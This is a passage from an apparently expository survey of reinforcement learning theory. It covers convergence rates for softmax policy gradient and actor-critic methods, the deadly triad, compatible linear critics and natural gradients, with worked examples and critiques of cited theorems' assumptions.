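Most actors store scores and turn them into probabilities with a softmax. For a table of scores $\theta(s,a)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The extra factor $\pi(a|s)$ weakens the argument above. A gradient near zero may mean either that no better action exists or that one exists but the policy almost never chooses it, as with the player who called with a king only 1% of the time.

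Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent still reaches the optimal policy in the limit, but their proof gives no convergence rate. They assumed exact gradients, a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ and a positive starting probability for every state. Under these conditions, no state's value falls at any step, so the values converge. They then supposed that some action still has a positive advantage in the limit, and showed that this contradicts how gradient ascent changes the scores.

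Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a convergence rate in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Under essentially the same conditions, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most a constant divided by $c^2t$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the optimal action in any state at any time during training. They also proved that $c$ is always positive and that no constant step size up to 1 gives a faster rate than $1/t$. In a single state with $K$ actions that start out equally likely and rewards between 0 and 1, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. With three actions, training therefore takes at most 4,500 steps to come within 0.01 of the best reward.

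From other starting points, $c$ can be much smaller. Mei and colleagues ran the method on three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 steps. In the second run, the 0.9 action started out five times more likely than the best one, so its probability grew first. Once it dominated, the average reward was about 0.9, and the best action's updates were small because they were proportional to its advantage of only 0.1 multiplied by its tiny probability.

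With many states, even a uniform start doesn't help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, assumed exact gradients, equally likely start states, equally likely actions at the outset and a step size $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$. For every $\gamma$ above 0.96 and every large enough number of states $|S|$, they constructed a decision process with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

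$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and do not depend on the problem.

The construction is a chain of states in which the policy can learn the best action in each main state only after it has settled in earlier ones. Until then, the probability of that action falls, and recovery takes longer the more it has fallen. Li and colleagues show that the time needed for a state is roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. If the first state takes 1,000 steps, every second state after it takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. This is consistent with the $1/t$ rate because the bound also depends on $c$, which reflects the delay. Agarwal and colleagues had already conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in the number of states.

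The hard cases are large and artificial. The theorem requires a number of states proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, which is about 1.4 billion at $\gamma=0.97$, multiplied by a factor that Li and colleagues leave unspecified. But these cases show that a table and perfect gradients together do not guarantee learning in a reasonable time.

The natural policy gradient avoids the problem by rescaling the gradient so that, in a table, each score changes in proportion to its advantage, without the factors $d^\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$. For the player who calls with a king 1% of the time, an ordinary step of size 0.4 raises that probability to about 1.02%, while a natural step of the same size raises it to 3.2%. The table below compares the guarantees for exact gradients. $D$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state frequencies to the starting probabilities, and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

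| Tabular actor update | Guarantee | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on probabilities | Best policy so far is within $\varepsilon$ after order $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ steps | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Gradient ascent on softmax scores | Current policy's shortfall falls as $1/(c^2t)$, with $c$ possibly minute | Mei and colleagues |
| The same, with a penalty that grows without limit as any probability nears zero | Best policy so far is within $\varepsilon$ after order $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert^2D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ steps | Agarwal and colleagues |
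| Softmax scores with an entropy bonus | Error shrinks exponentially in $t$, but towards the best policy with the bonus included | Mei and colleagues |
| Natural policy gradient | Within $\varepsilon$ after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, whatever the number of states | Agarwal and colleagues |

### When both tables learn from samples

A critic that is still learning does not supply exact gradients, so these results cover only half of an actor-critic method. *Global Convergence of the ODE Limit for Online Actor-Critic Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Sirignano, 2021) analyses two tables that learn at the same time from a stream of experience. It proves that, as the steps get smaller, the learner follows a system of differential equations whose policy approaches the optimum. The policy's shortfall from the optimum is of order $1/\log t$, so halving the bound means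 squaring the training time. The proof requires every state to be a possible starting state, an actor learning rate of $1/(1+t)$ and a rate of random exploration that falls as $1/(1+\log^2(t+1))$.

Two papers from 2026 reach a far better rate, and both assume tables for the actor and the critic. They study single-loop methods, which update the actor and critic at every step, as practical programs do, instead of letting the critic finish before each actor step. Both obtain a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. This is the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$.

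The first is *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, February 2026). Noise in the critic had limited the previous record for single-loop methods to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Kumar and colleagues reduce that noise by adding a form of momentum to the critic's update, a running average of past updates with a correction for their age. They also draw the critic's samples from a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all experience so far, so memory use grows without limit. They describe the method as compatible with neural networks, but the theorem covers a finite number of states, a softmax table and a table of action values.

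The theorem has two weak points. Its proof uses the softmax version of gradient domination, so the constant in front of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ contains the same $c$ that Li and colleagues showed can be minute. The more serious problem is an exploration assumption. It requires one positive number $\lambda$ for which

$$\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big]\big[(T^\pi Q)(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\lambda\sum_{s,a}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big]^2,$$

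whatever the policy, the critic's guesses $Q$ and the positive weights $D(s,a)$, which add up to 1. In words, the average critic update must always point towards the true values with at least a certain strength.

*Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) lists this paper among those whose exploration assumptions fail for tables. If $Q$ is wrong in only one entry and $D$ gives that entry a weight of one in a billion, the left-hand side is at most a billionth of the squared error. The weight can be arbitrarily small, so no $\lambda$ works. Considering only the weightings that occur in training would not obviously rescue the assumption, because a policy that approaches the optimum takes bad actions ever more rarely, and the weights of those entries shrink towards zero.

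Hamza and Chen's own theorem, from May, avoids the difficulty by collecting data with a separate, fixed behaviour policy that tries every action. They assume only that some policy can get from any state to any other. The actor moves a fraction $\omega_t$ of the way towards an improved policy, much like the fictitious-play actor of Perolat and colleagues, and the critic changes one entry per step. The proof uses both of the table's advantages. Writing $Q^*$ for the optimal action values, $Q_t$ for the critic's estimates and $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest error in any entry, Hamza and Chen show that

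$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_{t+1}}\|\le\big(1-\omega_t(1-\gamma)\big)\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_t}\|+\frac{2\omega_t}{1-\gamma}\|Q_t-Q^{\pi_t}\|+\text{a small term}.$$

The first term on the right describes policy iteration with small steps. The second is the error caused by an imperfect critic. The small term vanishes if the actor always moves towards the critic's best action. A corresponding inequality for the critic contains the actor's error. If the actor's steps are small enough relative to the critic's, the sum of the two squared errors shrinks, and the guarantee holds for the final policy.

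For the simpler of Hamza and Chen's two critics, the proof at $\gamma=0.9$ needs an actor step below 1/16,000 of the critic's. They describe the method as single-timescale because the ratio of the two step sizes stays constant. The sample bound for that critic also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, which is $10^{14}$ at the same discount. Hamza and Chen say these constants are probably far from the best possible, and they leave function approximation to future work.

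### A critic with one weight for two states

A small example shows why that extension is hard. Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$ and assigns the value $w$ to one state and $2w$ to another. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and both transitions give reward 0. Both true values are therefore 0, which the critic can represent exactly with $w=0$.

Now train it only on the first transition. The temporal-difference error is $\delta=0+\gamma\cdot2w-w=(2\gamma-1)w$, and the derivative of the first state's value with respect to $w$ is 1. Each update is therefore

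$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma-1)w=\big(1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big)w.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 1.08. If $w$ starts at 1, it is about 2,200 after 100 updates, and it keeps growing. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Each increase in the first value raises the second by twice as much, so the critic's target rises faster than its estimate.

The Bellman operator remains a contraction. Applied to the values $(w,2w)$, it returns $(1.8w,0)$, reducing the largest error from $2w$ to $1.8w$. But the critic can only store pairs whose second value is twice the first, so it cannot store this result. Fitting the first state alone gives $(1.8w,3.6w)$. This fitting step raises the largest error to $3.6w$, which undoes the contraction.

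It takes three ingredients to produce this failure, and removing any one of them stops it:

- **Approximation.** A table with separate entries 1 and 2 would move the first towards $0.9\times2=1.8$ and stop there. The answer would still be wrong, because the second entry never changes, but it would stay bounded. Updating the second state as well would bring both values to 0.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the critic waited for the end of the episode and used the observed return of 0 as its target, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9.
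- **Off-policy data.** Anyone who passes through the first state must also pass through the second. An update there has $\delta=-2w$ and a derivative of 2, so it multiplies $w$ by 0.6. One update of each state then multiplies $w$ by about 0.65. The data need not be perfectly balanced. Up to six updates of the first state for every update of the second still let $w$ shrink, while seven make it grow.

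Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. An actor that relied on such a critic would receive ever larger corrections for rewards that do not exist. In Hamza and Chen's inequality, the critic's error would grow without limit, making the bound useless. They point out that corrected versions of temporal-difference learning can handle the triad, but these already use two sets of weights that learn at different speeds, so adding an actor leaves three interacting learners to analyse. The classical proofs for linear critics rely on a simpler approach, in which the critic is trained on data from the current policy and its features are chosen to be compatible with the actor.

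### An actor with one probability for two choices

Sharing parameters in the actor causes a different kind of failure. Nothing diverges, and the learner settles calmly on the wrong policy. Consider an agent that goes left or right twice. Left-left pays 1, right-right pays 2 and mixed choices pay 0. The actor uses one probability $p$ of going right for both choices, so its expected reward is

$$J(p)=(1-p)^2+2p^2,\qquad J'(p)=6p-2.$$

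The slope is negative below $p=1/3$ and positive above it. At small $p$, going right more often mostly produces mixed pairs, which give no reward. Gradient ascent from $p=0.3$ therefore moves to $p=0$, where the reward is 1, although the actor can represent $p=1$, where the reward is 2. An exact critic would not help, because the gradient is already exact.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a similar example that runs forever. An agent can be in a left or a right state. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right carries none, and moving between them carries a penalty of 2. If $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2, the best policy is to choose right in both states. But if an actor must use the same probability of choosing right in both states, and that probability starts close to zero, it gets stuck at zero.

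Take $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy that always chooses left. Its total discounted cost is 10 from the left state and 11 from the right state. One round of policy iteration would keep left in the left state, where choosing right for one period would raise the total to 11.9, and switch to right in the right state, where doing so for one period would lower the total to 9.9. The right state would then cost nothing, so a second round would choose right in the left state too, for a total cost of 2. The shared actor cannot take the first step because it cannot choose left in one state and right in the other. Bhandari and Russo call a set of policies closed under policy improvement if it always contains the result of such a step. The set of all tabular policies is closed, but the shared actor's set is not, even though it contains the optimal policy. Some smaller sets are also closed, so a full table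 is sufficient for avoiding these traps but not always necessary.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023) note in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* that a linear softmax actor with fewer features than actions can have exponentially many bad local maxima in a single state. They look for conditions on the features that prevent this.

In the left-right game, a table removes the trap. The table has three entries, one for the first choice, one for the second choice after going left and one for the second choice after going right. All three probabilities of going right start at 0.3, and the step size is 0.1. The probability of going right first falls initially, because going right is worth only 0.6 and going left is worth 0.7. Meanwhile, the other two entries improve independently, as the agent learns to go left after left and right after right. After three updates,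 going right first has become the better choice. Its probability has fallen only to about 0.28, and it then climbs to 1.

This works only if the agent keeps visiting the state that follows a first move to the right. If the probability of that move starts at 0.01 instead, the first update reduces it to 0. The entry for the second choice after going right then never changes again, and the agent ends up with 1 whether or not it uses a table. If one episode in ten starts in the neglected state, the entry there keeps improving, and after ten updates going right first has become the better choice. Agarwal and colleagues and Mei and colleagues also ensure that every state keeps being visited, by giving each one a positive starting probability.

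Each table entry must also correspond to a genuine state. A table with one entry for the first choice and one for the second shares no parameters between the two decisions, yet if both probabilities start at 0.3, they still fall to 0. An agent that has forgotten its first move cannot tell whether left or right will be rewarded, so one entry has to cover two different situations, and learning gets trapped again.

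## How is actor-critic proved to converge with linear function approximation?

The convergence proofs for linear critics rely on the fact that the actor's update requires only the policy gradient, not the true action values, which a critic with a few shared weights usually cannot represent. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that a critic with one weight per actor parameter is enough to compute this gradient exactly. They then proved that such a critic can track the actor's policy if the policy changes slowly enough.

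### What the actor needs from the critic

The objective here is $J(\theta)$, the long-run average reward per step. (Konda and Tsitsiklis minimize an average cost, which only flips the signs.) In this setting, $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the average after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\eta_\theta(s,a)$ be the share of steps in which the policy is in $s$ and takes $a$. Let $\psi_\theta(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ be the score, a vector with one component for each actor parameter. The policy gradient theorem becomes

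$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{s,a}\eta_\theta(s,a)\,Q_\theta(s,a)\,\psi^i_\theta(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, a weighted dot product of $Q_\theta$ and $\psi^i_\theta$ viewed as lists of numbers. We can replace $Q_\theta$ with its projection, the weighted least-squares fit that uses only linear combinations of the scores, without changing the gradient. This works because the error of the fit has zero inner product with every score.

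For example, suppose a coin toss at every step puts an agent in room A or room B, where it goes left or right. The reward is 1 for going left in A, 2 for going right in B, and 0 otherwise. The actor has one parameter $\theta$ and goes right with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ in both rooms, so the score is $1-p$ for right and $-p$ for left. The agent's action doesn't affect the coin toss, so the action values equal the immediate rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. At $p=0.5$, each room-action pair has probability $\frac14$, and the gradient is $\frac14(-0.5\times1+0.5\times2)=0.125$.

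A critic with one weight $r$ and the score as its only feature fits the values best at $r=0.5$. It assigns 0.25 to right and −0.25 to left in both rooms, so in room A it gives the worse action the higher value. But the gradient computed from these values is $\frac14\times4\times0.25\times0.5$, which is again 0.125.

Critic features are compatible with an actor if their linear combinations include all of its scores. An actor with 50 parameters therefore needs only 50 critic weights, even if the problem has infinitely many states. Konda and Tsitsiklis allow additional features, which help when some scores are nearly zero or nearly duplicate each other.

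### Why the actor must learn more slowly

The projection depends on the policy, so the critic's target moves whenever the actor does. While the policy stays fixed, the average critic update has the form

$$r\leftarrow r+\alpha_k\,(h_\theta-G_\theta r),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the critic's step size and the vector $h_\theta$ and matrix $G_\theta$ depend on the policy and the features. If $G_\theta$ is positive definite, the update pulls $r$ towards the solution $\bar r(\theta)=G_\theta^{-1}h_\theta$. The diverging two-state critic had the single number −0.8 in place of $G_\theta$. Data from the current policy give $G_\theta$ the right sign, provided no feature duplicates a combination of the others or a constant.

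Now let the actor move with step size $\beta_k$. Each of its steps shifts $\bar r(\theta)$ by at most some multiple $C\beta_k$, while each critic step removes a fraction of about $a\alpha_k$ of the existing error, for some $a>0$. The two effects balance at an error of roughly

$$\frac{C\beta_k}{a\,\alpha_k},$$

which vanishes if $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ tends to zero. With $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$, for instance, the critic's step is 16 times the actor's after a thousand updates and 250 times after a million. From the critic's side, the policy is nearly fixed. From the actor's side, the critic has nearly finished learning.

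This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which the shrinking steps average out. The full proof shows that the critic's weights stay bounded and that their distance from $\bar r(\theta_k)$ tends to zero with probability 1. Konda and Tsitsiklis also scale down the actor's step when the critic's weights are large, so that a large early error in the critic cannot move the policy far.

### Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem

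For finite states and actions, the theorem has four main assumptions:

- **Policy.** Every action has positive probability in every state, and the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$. The scores are bounded.
- **Exploration.** Some particular state $x^*$ has at least a fixed chance of being reached within a fixed number of steps, whatever policies the actor uses on the way.
- **Features.** The critic's features are compatible, bounded and smooth in $\theta$. They also stay linearly independent of each other and of the constant function, by a margin that holds for every policy.
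- **Step sizes.** The sums of $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, and $\sum_k(\beta_k/\alpha_k)^d$ is finite for some $d>0$.

The critic can learn in two ways, which differ in how far back each temporal-difference error reaches. A TD(1) critic uses the error to correct its predictions for all steps since the last visit to $x^*$. The errors of later steps then replace the estimates that earlier steps relied on, so bootstrapping leaves no bias in the limit. A TD($\lambda$) critic, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, weakens the correction by a factor $\lambda$ for every step back. The theorem states that, with probability 1:

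- with a TD(1) critic, $\liminf_k|\nabla J(\theta_k)|=0$
- for every $\varepsilon>0$, a TD($\lambda$) critic with $\lambda$ close enough to 1 gives $\liminf_k|\nabla J(\theta_k)|<\varepsilon$.

The second guarantee is weaker because TD($\lambda$) does not find the exact projection. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the resulting error in the gradient is at most $C(1-\lambda)$ for some constant $C$. The actor improves on average while the true gradient is larger than this error, but may stop improving once the gradient is smaller. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound ten times smaller, though $C$ is unknown in practice. The theorem offers no useful guarantee for the simple one-step critic, which corresponds to $\lambda=0$.

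The proof ends with a contradiction. While the critic tracks well, the average reward rises by about $\beta_k|\nabla J|^2$ per step, apart from scaling and noise. If the gradient's norm stayed above some positive level forever, these gains would add up to infinity, because the $\beta_k$ sum to infinity. But the average reward is bounded, so the norm must repeatedly fall below any positive level.

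This argument doesn't compare the policy with the best one, so it proves convergence only to stationary points. In the earlier left-right game, a compatible critic would still lead the shared actor to the worse pair. The coin-toss example doesn't have this problem, because its average reward, $(1+p)/2$, increases with $p$. But even at $p=1$ the agent earns 1 per step, while a tabular policy could earn 1.5 by going left in A and right in B.

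The margin in the third assumption is also hard to guarantee. In the coin-toss example, the average squared score is $p(1-p)$. As this falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.01$, the pull on the critic's weight weakens. A softmax actor that may become nearly deterministic therefore violates the assumption if the critic uses the raw scores as features. Keeping $p$ between 0.05 and 0.95 and rescaling the feature would restore the margin.

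With continuous states and actions, the theorem also requires a single stability condition to hold for all policies. Konda and Tsitsiklis call this one of their most restrictive assumptions. Their example of a system that meets it is a warehouse whose stock can be any real number, with negative values for unmet demand. The policy orders enough to bring stock up to a randomly drawn level, and the actor adjusts the centre of the distribution from which that level is drawn. The condition holds because, under every policy in the family, demand reduces a large surplus and a large backlog triggers an order.

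### How many samples does it take?

The 2003 theorem gives no convergence rate, but *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2023) proves one for an algorithm close to the simple loop that practitioners use. The agent follows a single trajectory and updates the actor, the critic and an estimate of the average reward once per step. The critic estimates state values as $\phi(s)^\top w$, with fixed features $\phi$. For a run of $T$ steps, all step sizes are constant multiples of $1/\sqrt T$. The actor is slower than the critic only by a fixed ratio $c$, so the two-timescale argument does not apply.

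Chen and Zhao instead bound three errors together: the average squared errors of the reward estimate and the critic, which we can write as $Y$ and $Z$, and the average squared gradient $G$. One of their inequalities is

$$Y\le O\!\left(\frac{\log^2T}{\sqrt T}\right)+l_1\sqrt{YG},$$

where $l_1$ is proportional to $c$. The square root makes the errors depend on each other, but any inequality $x\le u+l\sqrt{xy}$ implies $x\le2u+l^2y$. Each error is therefore at most a small term plus a multiple of the others. If the ratio $c$ is small enough, an error shrinks on its way around the loop, and substituting the inequalities into one another leaves only the small terms:

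$$\frac1{T-\tau}\sum_{t=\tau}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2=O\!\left(\frac{\log^2T}{\sqrt T}\right)+O(\varepsilon_{\text{app}}).$$

Here $\tau$ is a short initial period that grows like $\log T$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, is the root-mean-square error of the values that the critic would eventually learn, maximized over all policies. Apart from this term, the sample complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, ignoring logarithms. According to Chen and Zhao, an earlier analysis with an inner loop for the critic gave $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and a two-timescale analysis by Yue Wu and colleagues gave $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$.

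The $\varepsilon$ in this result bounds the squared gradient. Halving the length of the gradient means dividing $\varepsilon$ by 4, which takes about 16 times as many samples. The tabular rates of Hamza and Chen and of Kumar and colleagues have the same exponent, but their $\varepsilon$ bounds the shortfall from the best policy, which is a much stronger target.

The assumptions remain demanding. Under every policy, the influence of the starting state must decay at a uniform exponential rate, and a matrix that plays the role of $G_\theta$ must be positive definite by a uniform margin. Even a full table of state values violates the second condition, because adding the same number to every entry leaves all temporal-difference errors unchanged. Fixing one entry at zero would remove this problem.

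### Removing the critic's leftover error

With fixed features, more data cannot remove $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes it by returning to compatible features. These make the analysis harder, because each actor update changes both the values the critic is learning and the features it uses to represent them.

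Their critic applies each temporal-difference error to the current step and the previous $k$ steps. The solution it approaches differs from the exact projection by at most a constant times $\rho^k$, where $\rho<1$ describes how quickly the influence of past states fades. With $\rho=0.9$, this bound is about a thousand times smaller at $k=66$ than at $k=0$. Letting $k$ grow like $\log T$ is enough to keep the bias below the other errors. The average squared gradient is then $O(\log^3T/\sqrt T)$, with no leftover term from the critic, so the sample complexity is again of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

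The proof compares the real critic with hypothetical critics with frozen features and a frozen policy, and bounds the difference by how far the actor has moved in $k$ steps. It also requires the scores to stay linearly independent by a positive margin, the condition that fails when a softmax actor is nearly deterministic.

Compatible features also simplify the natural policy gradient, which equals the ideal critic's weight vector. In the coin-toss example this weight is 0.5 at every $p$, so the natural step does not shrink near $p=0$ as the ordinary gradient does. For actor-critic with the natural step, Wang and colleagues prove that after order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, the best policy so far is within $\varepsilon$ plus a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}}$ of the optimum. The extra term measures how badly the scores fit the advantages. In the coin-toss example, $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}}$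 is 0.75, and the shared actor can never get closer than 0.5 to the optimum. The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy's choices are never rarer under the current policy by more than a fixed factor.

### Letting the actor learn faster than the critic

Critic-actor methods, which Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin introduced for the tabular case in 2023, reverse the two speeds, so the actor is fast and the critic is slow. The actor settles on a good policy for the critic's current values, and the critic then moves towards the values that this policy produces. This resembles value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available reward plus the next state's value, whereas ordinary actor-critic resembles policy iteration.

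Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, extend the idea to linear critics. They give a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ for any $\delta > 0$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the critic's average squared error. The actor approaches stationary points of a perturbed objective, whose gradient equals the true gradient plus an error caused by the critic's features. They also prove convergence with probability 1, a result they point out is missing for single-timescale methods such as Chen and Zhao's.

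For $\delta$ to be close to zero, the actor's and critic's step sizes must shrink at almost the same rate. In Panda and Bhatnagar's example, the actor's step size is proportional to $t^{-0.5}$ and the critic's to $t^{-0.51}$, and the sample complexity is about $\varepsilon^{-2.08}$. After a million steps, the ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's has fallen by only 13%.

One assumption, as printed, has a more basic problem. It bounds the difference between the scores of any two actions in any two states by a multiple of the distance between two parameter settings. If the two settings are the same, the bound is zero, so all scores must be equal. Scores average to zero in every state, so they must all be zero, and the policy cannot depend on its parameters. The intended assumption probably compares scores for the same action in the same state.

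Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, make that correction and report a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. They multiply the actor's step size by $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the gap between the speeds keeps growing but too slowly to affect the exponent. However, they add a new assumption, that for some $\kappa>0$ and every state, action and vector $x$,

$$x^\top\psi\psi^\top x\ge\kappa\|x\|^2.$$

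The left-hand side is the square of $\psi^\top x$, which is zero whenever $x$ is perpendicular to the score. With two or more actor parameters, such a nonzero $x$ always exists, so the assumption cannot hold. A lower bound on the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ over states and actions could hold, but the theorem would need a proof under that condition. The new rate also uses step sizes of order $t^{-1/2}$, which violate the usual conditions for convergence with probability 1 because their squares have an infinite sum.

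The table compares these results. They all concern a single agent that sees the state, maximizes average reward and learns from data generated by its current policy. The rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Result | Critic and main assumptions | What becomes small | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | Compatible features, uniform exploration, ever slower actor | Lower limit of the gradient | None given |
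| Chen and Zhao | Fixed features, uniform mixing, constant speed ratio | Average squared gradient, up to critic error | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary gradient | Compatible features, independent scores, uniform mixing | Average squared gradient | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Wang and colleagues, natural gradient | The same, plus coverage of the optimal policy's choices | Shortfall of the best policy so far, up to actor error | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
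| Panda and Bhatnagar, first version | Fixed features, faster actor, a condition on scores that no learning actor meets | Critic's average squared error | $\varepsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ |
| Panda and Bhatnagar, logarithmic gap | Fixed features, faster actor, a condition that fails with two or more actor parameters | Critic's average squared error | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

### Learning from old data with a functional critic

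Practical systems often reuse data from earlier policies, which brings back the risk of a diverging critic. Even a stable critic becomes outdated each time the actor changes. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, address both problems with a critic that takes the policy itself as an input:

$$\hat Q(\pi,s,a)=\phi^\pi(s,a)^\top\xi.$$

When the actor changes, the features $\phi^\pi$ change with it, but the weights $\xi$ can stay the same. Differentiating the critic with respect to its policy input also estimates how the action values change with the policy, which is the term that Degris, White and Sutton left out of their off-policy update in 2012.

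The algorithm evaluates a reference policy from another policy's data. It holds the bootstrapped targets fixed for many updates before refreshing them, so each round is an ordinary regression problem. The actor then takes several steps with the same critic, until a measure of the gradient's unreliability exceeds a threshold and the current actor becomes the new reference. The agent switches to a new data-collecting policy only when the old one no longer covers the feature directions that matter for the reference policy. After $M$ actor updates with step size $\eta$, the average squared gradient is at most

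$$\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)}{\eta M}+\text{a term of order }(\epsilon+\mathcal E)^2,$$

where $J^*$ and $J_0$ are the best and initial values of the discounted objective, $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the evaluation and $\mathcal E$ is an approximation error that more data cannot reduce. The target is still a stationary point.

The proof requires strong assumptions about the features. The first is that a single weight vector $\xi^*$ gives the exact action values of every policy in the class. A single feature equal to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, with a weight of 1, would satisfy this, but the critic is needed precisely because those values are unknown, so suitable features have to be found without them.

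The second assumption is Bellman completeness. If the critic can represent a set of values, it must also be able to represent the result of applying the Bellman operator to them, up to the error $\mathcal E$. The same new weights must work for all policies. The two-state critic that diverged lacked this property.

A third assumption is that a critic with accurate values at a reference policy also has an accurate gradient there. This can easily fail. Suppose a critic predicts the reward of a policy as $a+bp$, where $p$ is the probability of going right. Evaluating only the policy with $p=0.3$ determines $a+0.3b$ but not the slope $b$, which the actor needs.

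Bai and colleagues justify the first assumption with a local argument. Near a reference policy, action values change almost linearly with the policy, so features based on the distance from the reference can represent them approximately. But the weights then depend on the reference, whereas the theorem uses the same $\xi^*$ throughout. These features also leave the slope unknown, because the distance is zero at the reference policy, so evaluating that policy gives no information about the weights that determine the gradient. The local argument therefore supports the first assumption only approximately and generally conflicts with the third.

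The theorem covers only linear critics with known features. Bai and colleagues also trained a neural version, which matched or exceeded tuned variants of soft actor-critic and TD3, another popular method, on eight simulated dog and humanoid tasks. The main experiments omit the theorem's checks on when to replace the data and the critic, so they do not test the method under the conditions where the proof applies.

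## When does learning reach the best policy, and do the proofs cover neural networks?

Most theorems for linear critics guarantee only a stationary point. Theorems that go further usually bound the shortfall from the best policy by two terms:

$$J^*-J(\theta_t)\le\text{optimization error}+\text{approximation error}.$$

The optimization error shrinks during training. The approximation error, which measures how badly the features fit the values the actor needs, remains however long training lasts. For example, Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound of the form $c_1/\sqrt t+c_2\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ for the natural policy gradient with a linear softmax actor, and later work made the first term shrink exponentially. A table has no approximation error, and gradient domination then rules out bad stationary points.

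Even in a problem with a single state, learning can fail when the features fit well and succeed when they fit badly.

### Ranking matters more than fit

Consider one state, $K$ actions and known rewards $r$. Each action has a row of features in a matrix $X$, and the actor turns the scores $X\theta$ into probabilities with a softmax. A natural-gradient step adds $\eta\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top r$ to the parameters. Apart from the step size $\eta$, these are the weights of the least-squares fit to the rewards, so every step changes the scores by $\eta\hat r$, where $\hat r=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top r$ is the fit itself. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

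$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a)}{\pi_{t+1}(b)}=\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(b)}\,e^{\eta(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}.$$

The fit never changes, so the action with the highest fitted reward eventually takes all the probability. Mei and colleagues drew the consequence in their 2023 paper. Natural policy gradient reaches the best action from every starting point if and only if the fit ranks that action strictly first. The shortfall then shrinks exponentially. (This version of the method gives all actions equal weight in the fit. Weighting them by the current policy would make $\hat r$ change during training.)

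Take three actions, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and an actor with one feature:

| Feature of A, B, C | Fitted rewards | Length of the error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.90, 0.99, 0 | 0.13 | B |
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.97, 0.48, −0.48 | 0.64 | A |

The better fit leads to the wrong action, B. With $\eta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the ratio of B's probability to A's grows by 9% per step, and B reaches a probability of 0.99 after 50 steps. With the worse fit, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by 62% per step, and A reaches 0.99 after 10 steps.

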